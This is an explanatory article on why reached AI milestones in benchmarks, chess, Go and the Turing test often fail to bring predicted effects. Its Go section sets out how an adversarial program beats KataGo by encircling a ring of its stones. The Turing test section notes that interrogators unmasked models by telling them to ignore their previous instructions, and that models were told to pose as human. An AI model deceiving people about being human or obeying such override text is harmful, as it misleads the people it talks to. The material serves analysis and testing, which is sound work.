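# Why reached AI milestones often fail to bring their predicted consequences

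## Milestones, predictions and how to tell that one has failed

Predictions about artificial intelligence often combine a claim that machines will reach some level of ability with a claim that work, security or public life will then change. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, predicted that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. A 2025 column in the Taipei Times recalled his prediction and added that the United States now has a shortage of radiologists. There are several possible explanations. The software may have performed worse than radiologists, hospitals may not have used software that worked well, or they may have used it and found that radiologists had more to do than before. Determining which of these happened requires separate measures of the software's ability and its effect on radiologists' work.

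A milestone is a capability result stated clearly enough to tell whether a system has reached it. Writing a passable essay for a high-school history class is a milestone if the grader is specified, but "understanding history" is too vague to be one. A predicted consequence is an economic, security or social effect that someone said in advance would follow a milestone.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most discussed goal in the field, is a poor milestone by this standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by its human authors, lists eight definitions of AGI. One, "transformative AI", means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition makes the consequence part of the milestone, so the prediction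 that reaching it will transform the world cannot fail. Helen Toner (2026) recommends that people who expect a "phase change" name the specific milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research, and say why.

### Benchmarks and saturation

Many recent milestones are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), covers 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90, according to Sarma and colleagues. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, and MMLU became saturated, meaning that its scores hardly distinguished one leading model from another.

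Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions for saturation: the best models' scores are statistically alike, and they lie close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. Where only the first condition holds, they speak of stagnation. To put a number on the bunching, they divide the gap between the best score (s₁) and the fifth-best (s₅) by the standard error of that gap (SE):

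R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

The index S runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the gap between the best and fifth models becomes small relative to SE. The method treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100 (the square root), so that huge tests do not dominate. If the best model scores 90 percent on such a test and the fifth scores 80 percent, SE is 0.05, R is 2 and S is about 0.02, so the test still separates them. If the fifth model instead scores 88 percent, S rises to about 0.82.

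Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Larger tests were less saturated, and older ones tended to be more so. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. The count of 29 depends on how much weight the index gives to test size. When Akhtar and colleagues changed that weight, the ranking of benchmarks barely moved, but fewer than a quarter stayed in the same category. The index also measures only the bunching, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

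A saturated benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task, that the test can no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, or that models have become overfitted to its particular questions. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, where OpenAI found that some of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions and that scores increasingly reflected what models had seen in training.

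### From a test score to an effect

In 2016 Katja Grace and others asked AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, a survey published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). One of the 32 was providing phone banking services as well as a human. Suppose someone had added that bank call centres would then close. Five steps lead from the result to that effect:

1. The test score. A system handles a fixed set of recorded calls as well as bank staff do.
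2. The same ability outside the test. It does as well with real callers, who mumble, change their minds and sometimes lie.
3. Adoption. Banks connect it to their account records, satisfy regulators and settle who pays for its mistakes.
4. The direct effect. Banks that use it need fewer hours of staff time per call.
5. The net effect once others have responded. Cheaper calls may bring more calls, and fraudsters may learn to fool the system, so that banks hire people to catch them.

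Sarma and colleagues use a coarser version with three stages: a capability exists, people deploy it, and society measurably changes. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months, though signing up is a much smaller step than reorganising a workplace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in their newsletter AI Snake Oil that even AGI would not shock the economy, because diffusion (the spread of a technology into actual use) takes decades.

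That argument applies to economies. A harm that needs only one capable user can occur before widespread adoption, so Sarma and colleagues advise that safety measures follow capability, while labour policy can follow observed effects. Slow diffusion can also lead to sudden economic change. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model of firms made up of people and machines. In the model, capabilities grow fast in many areas with little economic change until AI passes a threshold in coordinating work, when the economy shifts suddenly toward a giant AI firm. The paper explicitly describes this as a result of its assumptions and not a forecast, but the model shows how a large effect could follow a long period of little change.

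### Dates and conditional forecasts

The forecast that milestone M will happen by year T, with probability P(M by T), is separate from the forecast that consequence C will follow if M happens, with probability P(C | M). The first covers only the first step toward C and the second covers all the rest, so a person can be right about either one and wrong about the other.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted both a milestone and its consequence in a single passage, which Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a review of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 13 to 30. He expressed more confidence about what would follow. Once a machine could design a better machine, he wrote, an "explosion" would "clearly occur" and people would no longer need to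 work. Good later named 1978, and later still about 1994, give or take ten years. Those dates passed without such a machine, so his timing was wrong, but this is no evidence about the explosion, because the condition for it had not been met. A conditional forecast can be tested only after some system has reached the milestone, whether early or late.

The conditional part is also the part experts now disagree about most. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, proven forecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what the US economy would look like under each. In the rapid scenario, machines surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, yet the experts forecast annual growth of only around 4 percent. The experts' disagreement about the long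 run came mostly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast it would arrive.

Forecasters have nevertheless recorded dates far more often than effects. Muehlhauser used a collection of 65 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 such predictions, in which the two could not distinguish experts' dates from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. These collections somewhat overstate the imbalance because their compilers were looking for dates. Muehlhauser also warns that the 65 forecasts came from a narrow set of people.

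The surveys are better evidence, because their designers could have asked anything. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well on dates. About seven years later, Scott Alexander scored their median forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and had correctly dated the school essay to 2023. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. Nobody can score the researchers on how essay-writing machines would affect schools, because the milestone questions covered only timing.

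When these surveys asked about effects, no event could settle the questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, asked whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity in the long run. The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defined such intelligence as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." It also asked about "full automation of labor", which Sarma and colleagues take to include deployment. But the 2016 wording, as Alexander quotes it, asks when "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation, which is also a question about feasibility.

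Forecasting tournaments show the same tendency. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and proven forecasters, and 38 of their near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. For AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights benchmark scores, which participants underestimated. Systematic forecasts of effects are newer. Karger and colleagues asked about 2030 and 2050, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the institute's standing expert panel and AI's impact on society by 2040. It is too early to score either. Older conditional forecasts have to come from speeches, interviews and essays. People remember the striking failures best, so a list of these forecasts cannot give a failure rate.

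### What a fair test needs

To count as a failed prediction, a claim must be on record, and the record must support the way later critics interpret it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote the line as a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser notes that, in context, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including some manual and service work, and so did not predict that work would disappear. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

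Some system must also have met the milestone as the forecaster defined it. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat human players who included a World Series of Poker champion, and three judges agreed that this satisfied the survey's poker milestone. Alexander notes that the researchers surveyed in 2022 still expected the milestone to be reached in 2027. Benchmarks can also change while keeping their names. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven AI systems on two versions of a measure from the evaluation group METR, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new, though this estimate is loose because it rests on only seven systems. A forecast that named a threshold on the old version can be judged only by a result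 on that version or by a defensible conversion from the new one.

A prediction also needs a time limit, because without one nobody can tell an absent effect from a late one. It needs a measure of the consequence and a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, experts expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, but attributed only about half of the fall to AI. Separating AI's effect from other causes is already a problem in present data. Karger and colleagues cite one study that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and another that found similar declines in Denmark with no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI.

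With those requirements in hand, a conditional forecast whose milestone has come can end in one of six ways.

| Outcome | What happened after the milestone |
|---|---|
| Arrived | The predicted effect appeared within the time limit, at roughly the predicted size, over and above the baseline |
| Late | The predicted effect appeared after the time limit |
| Different in kind | A measurable effect followed, but a different one from the effect predicted |
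| Prevented by a response | The effect was likely, and people took identifiable steps that stopped it |
| Absent | The time limit passed, and an adequate measure shows no such effect |
| Undetermined | The time limit has not passed, or the prediction, the milestone or the measure is too unclear to judge |

When the size of an effect was the point of a prediction, a much smaller effect counts as absent. If someone forecast mass unemployment and only a few firms slowed their hiring, the forecast failed.

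"Prevented" is the outcome most open to abuse, because anyone whose warning did not come true can say that the warning worked. A claim of prevention needs its own evidence of who acted and when, and preferably of what happened where nobody acted. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts sometimes change what they describe. Gordon Moore called Moore's Law, the forecast of steady progress in computer chips, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies planned around it. Similarly, a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts.

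### If-then commitments

Some AI companies have built safety promises on conditional forecasts. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay development or release if necessary. The triggering capability is called a capability threshold, or tripwire. In Karnofsky's main example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Each threshold rests on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the capability could lead to the harm. The safeguards bring expense and delay without benefit if the capability does not lead to the harm, and they come too late if a lesser capability is enough. Evaluators cannot run a realistic trial of weapon-building, so they mostly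 use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A poor score on these suggests that the model is below the threshold, but a good score does not show that any later step in the threat model would follow. Effective safeguards also make the threat model harder to check, because the absence of an attack could mean either that the safeguards stopped one or that nobody would have succeeded anyway.

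## Chess and Go: superhuman play without general intelligence

Early AI researchers worked on chess because they thought playing it well required the kind of thinking people use for other problems. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first chess programs, NSS, which considered only a few moves at a time and chose them by goals a human player would recognise, such as keeping the king safe. They wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*.

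Douglas Hofstadter made a similar prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Asked whether any chess program would ever beat everyone, he speculated that only "programs of general intelligence" would, and that such a program might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who quotes this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, thought it far-fetched even in 1979.

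These predictions are about what kind of machine could win, not about jobs or society. They imply that a machine that could win would also have much wider abilities. Slow adoption cannot explain their failure, because researchers can test what else a chess program can do whether or not it is widely adopted.

### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Its basic method was to search through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It scored each final position and then worked backwards, on the assumption that each side would always pick its best move. The value of an earlier position was therefore the highest value among the positions one move away when it was Deep Blue's turn, and the lowest when it was the opponent's.

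Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program skip most of the search. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it drops that move without looking at the other replies. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking six moves ahead for each side means about 35¹² lines of play. Pruning can at best reduce this to about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on average, so it could have examined that many in about nine seconds.

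Deep Blue's speed came largely from 480 custom chips, which supplied most of its computing power (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). The engineers based its scoring of positions on human knowledge. According to design slides from the Hot Chips conference, they aimed to put every evaluation term found in chess books onto the chip, then add terms for every known weakness of computer players. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who helped build the machine, also credit a database of grandmaster games and search extensions, which followed some lines of play more deeply than others.

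Little of this was useful outside chess. The chips and scoring terms applied to nothing else, and the search depended on exact rules and, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy observed, on the fairly small number of choices in the game. Years before the match, the games researcher Jonathan Schaeffer complained that most computer chess was engineering rather than science. He also predicted, in a passage quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, that its conventional methods would yield "little of further interest to the AI community".

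Davis was writing in 1996, after an earlier match that Kasparov had won, but he already considered Hofstadter's forecast disproved. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Hofstadter himself came to see the machine as irrelevant and thought it revealed nothing about how people play. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked in a profile by James Somers, *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, excerpted by Longreads.

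As written, Newell, Shaw and Simon's prediction did not come true. They may have had in mind a machine that chose its moves as people do, and Deep Blue did not choose its moves that way. But if only a human-like chess program counts as successful, the prediction cannot fail, because any such program would reveal something about human thought by definition.

### AlphaGo and the methods that followed

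Deep Blue's approach was poorly suited to Go. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates that a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions. The best-case calculation that took Deep Blue nine seconds in chess would take the same hardware about two weeks in Go. Programmers also had no good way to write rules for scoring an unfinished Go position, because Go has no measure as simple as counting the pieces each side has left in chess.

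AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, learned to judge positions instead. DeepMind trained it in stages:

1. A neural network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million examples. On its own, this "policy" network won 11 percent of games against Pachi, an existing program that did not use deep learning.
2. A copy of the network then played earlier versions of itself, and the training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After more than a million games, it beat Pachi 85 percent of the time.
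3. The improved network played another 30 million games against itself. From these a second, "value" network learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

AlphaGo still searched through possible moves during a match, but the networks kept the search small. The policy network from the first stage picked out moves worth considering, and the value network scored the positions they led to. A faster, cruder policy also played some games out to the end to give a second estimate of a position's value. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

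The learned parts could be retrained for other problems, unlike Deep Blue's chips. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, AlphaZero (2018) also played chess and shogi, and MuZero (2020) played Atari video games without being given the rules. Dean also lists uses outside games. MuZero's approach improved a part of YouTube's video compression by about 4 percent, and more specialised descendants brought gains of 5 to 30 percent in areas including chip layout and sorting routines. Another descendant, AlphaProof, worked on olympiad mathematics.

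In nearly all of these problems, as in games, a computer can try something, score the result automatically and try again, millions of times. The method spread widely among such problems, but it did not produce a system that could also discuss poetry. Programs that can do that came mainly from a different line of work, training on large amounts of text, although their developers later added reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training of AlphaGo's second stage). Dean doubts that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, descends from AlphaGo in any real sense, despite the similar name.

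### What happened to the players

The early predictions did not address how superhuman programs would affect the games themselves. Chess has grown, and Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Not all of these members are active, and many joined because of the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, so the figure does not show that engines made chess popular. But it is evidence against the idea that people lose interest in a game once machines play it better.

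Professional Go also survived, at least at the top. Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading player, earned more than a billion won in prize money in each of four consecutive years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics* (2023). The winner of the 2026 LG Cup received 300 million won (Star News Korea, 2026). Champions' prizes are weak evidence about the incomes of teachers and lower-ranked professionals, which could have fallen.

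Lee Sedol's career is the best-known counterexample. He retired in November 2019 and told the Yonhap news agency that even as the top player he would face an entity that nobody could defeat. Lee had also been in dispute with the Korean players' association since 2016, so AI may not have been the only reason. But he has kept to his explanation. The headline of an August 2026 article by Yeon in South Korea's Financial News quotes him describing himself as a person who lost his job to AI.

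Cheating is the clearest harm. A phone can now run a chess program stronger than any human, so a player needs only a moment alone with one to cheat. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in the toilet during a tournament, and the international chess federation banned him for six years. Cheating online is even easier. Chess.com estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14 percent of its players ever cheat, but on a site that large this could still mean more than 100,000 accounts. Go has the same problem. In 2020 the Korean association suspended a young professional for a year for using an AI program in an online match.

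The programs have also made people better at Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. It used a Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Move quality changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these were better than earlier novelties. Because a program graded the moves, some of the rise may come from players memorising the openings that programs prefer.

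Which players gained most is less clear. According to Seoul Shinmun, Lee argued in a July 2026 lecture that AI had widened the gap between professionals because the top players use it better. But *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a study by Choi and colleagues of about 750,000 professional moves from the years around the first public release of a strong Go program, found that less skilled players gained more than highly skilled ones. It also found that young players improved more than older ones. These measurements are better evidence for that period than one former champion's impression, but they cover only the first years, so the gap could have widened later.

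### Strong programs that lose to odd play

Later research complicated the claim that machines had surpassed people at Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than AlphaGo's human opponents. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

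In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker's main strategy is to set up a small group and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly encircles the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses so many stones that it loses the game.

People can copy this strategy. One of the paper's authors, an expert but not a professional, used it to beat both KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, even when each ran 100,000 search steps per move. The same author won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. Top professionals normally cannot beat such programs.

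Retraining has only partly fixed the weakness. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, but Tseng and colleagues adapted the attacker and won 65 percent of games against one retrained version (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). After further retraining, another attacker still won 56 percent of games against a version running more than 65,000 search steps per move. The lower win rates suggest the training helped.

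Whether machines have reached "superhuman Go" therefore depends on how the milestone is worded. AlphaGo met the milestone of beating a top professional in a formal match. KataGo, in these tests, did not meet the stricter one of being unbeatable by any person, whatever that person plays. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers about another version, a program that beats the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. AlphaGo does not meet that one, because it trained on tens of millions of practice games. The difference between typical and deliberately awkward opponents matters most where someone has a reason to look for a weakness, as fraudsters would with an automated bank clerk.

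A match in July 2026 shows how much the conditions matter. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) described him as the first human to defeat it, but the author who used the ring attack had beaten it years earlier. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points according to the Yangcheng Evening News (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting his lead, Guancha (2026) reported. The result was impressive, since KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who had the same handicap, but it is not evidence that people have caught up.

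### The effect on governments and funding

One could object that AlphaGo did have large consequences, which we miss if we look for general intelligence. The best example is South Korea, whose government announced about one trillion won (some $860 million) for AI research over five years, two days after Lee's last game. Mark Zastrow reported in *Nature* that President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with teaching the country the importance of AI before it was too late. Since she named the match as a cause within days, it is hard to doubt that it affected at least the timing of the funding.

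For China, the argument rests more on timing. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and less than two months later the State Council published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), calls the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into the space race. But the Chinese government had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

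AI funding was also growing elsewhere. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, two years before the match, and Canada, where few people follow Go, funded a national AI strategy in March 2017. AlphaGo probably brought the Korean announcement forward and may have done the same for the Chinese plan, but the evidence that it caused the wider rise in funding is weak. In the terms of the earlier table, its effect on policy was different in kind from what the chess predictions had led people to expect. The effect also came quickly because governments were responding to what they inferred from the match about future systems, so it did not depend on anyone using AlphaGo.

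## The Turing test and fluent conversation

The British mathematician Alan Turing chose conversation as a test for machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), partly because a conversation can turn to almost any subject, while a chess program needs only one skill. In what is now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which.

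Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He expected both changes by about 2000 but did not say that one would cause the other.

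The 70 percent figure is easier to meet than it sounds, because an interrogator who guessed would be right half the time and the machine had to fool people in only 30 percent of games. Turing proposed judging success by whether interrogators went wrong as often with the machine as they did when a man pretended to be a woman, and did not offer the 70 percent figure as a pass mark. He was more cautious about a harder test with no questions barred, saying in a 1952 BBC broadcast that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

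### The Jones and Bergen experiments

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, reported the first experiments in which a machine passed a standard three-party version of the test. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (PNAS, 2026), added longer games.

Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes said which was the human. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the person being questioned.

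The researchers gave the language models one of two sets of instructions. In the plain version, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In the persona version, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

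| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the human. Inattentive interrogators would produce the same result, but these interrogators usually recognised ELIZA, so they could spot a weak program. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators in both groups chose it over the real person more often than chance would predict.

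For the 15-minute games, the researchers recruited 205 new Prolific participants and used GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before but still could not reliably pick out the human.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 met Turing's 30 percent figure overall even with plain instructions, though not among the students. His forecast about the game therefore came true roughly 25 years late. He also underestimated how much storage the computer would need. He assumed about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, but the 405 billion parameters of the LLaMa-3.1 version in the study take up thousands of times as much.

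### Short chats and untrained judges

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the experimenters made the test too easy, because a machine that fools ordinary people for a few minutes might not fool a trained judge for hours. He compares the result to that of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Its makers announced a historic milestone in 2014, but Marcus thinks the chatbot contributed nothing lasting to AI.

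In Jones and Bergen's study, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at identifying the human. But Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, offer rewards for accuracy or tell participants after each round whether they had been right. Training might well improve accuracy. Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few people tried either tactic, however, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

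Marcus also objects that the models needed coaching, and says that without the persona ChatGPT lost to ELIZA. The scores he has in mind, 21 percent for GPT-4o and 23 percent for ELIZA, are too close to show a real difference. But with plain instructions, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA, so the persona mattered. Turing would have allowed it, since he said in the 1952 broadcast that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human.

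The test's format also matters. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports an earlier experiment in which each participant spoke to only one partner and judged whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for real people. Talking to a person and a machine side by side should make the machine easier to spot, because the interrogator can compare them directly.

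A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has much stricter terms. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A computer could therefore convince the judges and still lose because they ranked the people as more human.

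Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus whether a computer would meet these terms before 2030. In late 2025, they put the chance at 85 percent. They estimated May 2029 for the similarly demanding test in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Machines have passed the short test with lay judges, but the Jones and Bergen results do not settle the bet.

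### Gullibility or humanlikeness

Marcus argues more broadly that the Turing test measures human gullibility and never measured intelligence. Interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human 23 percent of the time, which gives him some support. But many of them said it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI, so they were reasoning from a mistaken idea of how AI behaves. Carelessness alone also cannot explain why interrogators chose GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, since careless interrogators would pick the machine only about half the time.

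Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a system seems. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something an AI would know was one of the more reliable signs of a human. A model can score above 50 percent by matching the interrogator's idea of a person better than the actual person does. If Jones and Bergen are right, results could change as people's ideas about humans and machines change, even with the same models.

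Turing foresaw part of this. In his sample dialogue, the respondent declines to write a sonnet and takes 30 seconds to add two numbers, getting the answer wrong by 100. He also accepted that a machine might fail the test because it thought too differently from a human. In his introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland concludes that passing the test is arguably enough to show that a machine thinks, but that a machine could think without passing.

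Even the claim that passing the test is enough to show thought has had critics since 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that stored a reply to every possible conversation. It would pass by looking up answers, without thinking. Copeland replies that the table of answers would be astronomically large, and that Turing was making a claim about machines that could actually exist. This is a good answer to Shannon and McCarthy's objection, but it does not show that five minutes of small talk tests much thinking.

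### General AI as the next step

Many people have treated passing the Turing test as a sign that general intelligence has arrived or soon will. Under the rules of the Kurzweil bet, a computer has shown human-level intelligence if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, went further and defined the arrival of AGI as the moment someone develops a system that can pass a hard version of the test, in which the human competitor is in the top 5 percent and can consult experts.

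A separate Metaculus question, *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), asks how long AGI will take to arrive after a machine passes a weaker, text-only Turing test. In late 2025 the estimate was 1.3 years, from only 41 forecasters. Such a short delay makes sense if a machine needs most of the abilities of a general AI to pass the weaker test, much as Hofstadter had assumed about chess.

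Other forecasts on the site fit poorly with this one. In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that it would. Adding 1.3 years puts general AI at around 2027. Yet a much larger group expected the first general AI in June 2033, according to figures shown with Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Either the groups disagreed or the questions define general AI differently.

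If the result in the Jones and Bergen preprint of March 2025 counts as passing the weaker test, the 1.3 years ended in about July 2026. Whether general AI existed by then depends on the definition, so the outcome is undetermined. Language models have far wider abilities than Deep Blue had, but a five-minute chat adds little to the evidence for this, which comes from the other tasks they can do.

### Opinion about machine thought

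Turing thought it absurd to use an opinion poll to settle whether machines can think. But his social forecast is about what people say and believe, so polls are a reasonable way to check it.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that half of this forecast has come true. He says the use of words has changed, because ordinary people talk to language models and treat them as intelligent. But many experts still deny that the models have important features of intelligence, so general educated opinion has not changed.

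Surveys broadly support Turing on the use of words. In January 2025, a research centre at Elon University surveyed 500 American adults who used language models, a sample described in *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025). The centre's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports that 49 percent thought the models were smarter than themselves, but only 39 percent said their main model showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. Some users seem to consider a model smarter than themselves without agreeing that it thinks.

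Pollsters have changed their language too. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) asked Americans to compare AI's "thinking ability" with that of various public figures and with their own. This wording presupposes that AI has some thinking ability, which would have sounded strange in 1950. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only comparison for which more people rated AI worse than better.

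Questions about consciousness produce less consistent answers. BroBible reported that about a fifth of Americans in a Sentience Institute survey conducted between 2021 and 2023 thought some AI was already sentient. TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT* reported that 67 percent of people in a study of 300 attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. It is easier to agree that AI has "some degree" of consciousness than that it is sentient. Neither figure tests Turing's forecast directly, because a machine might think without being conscious.

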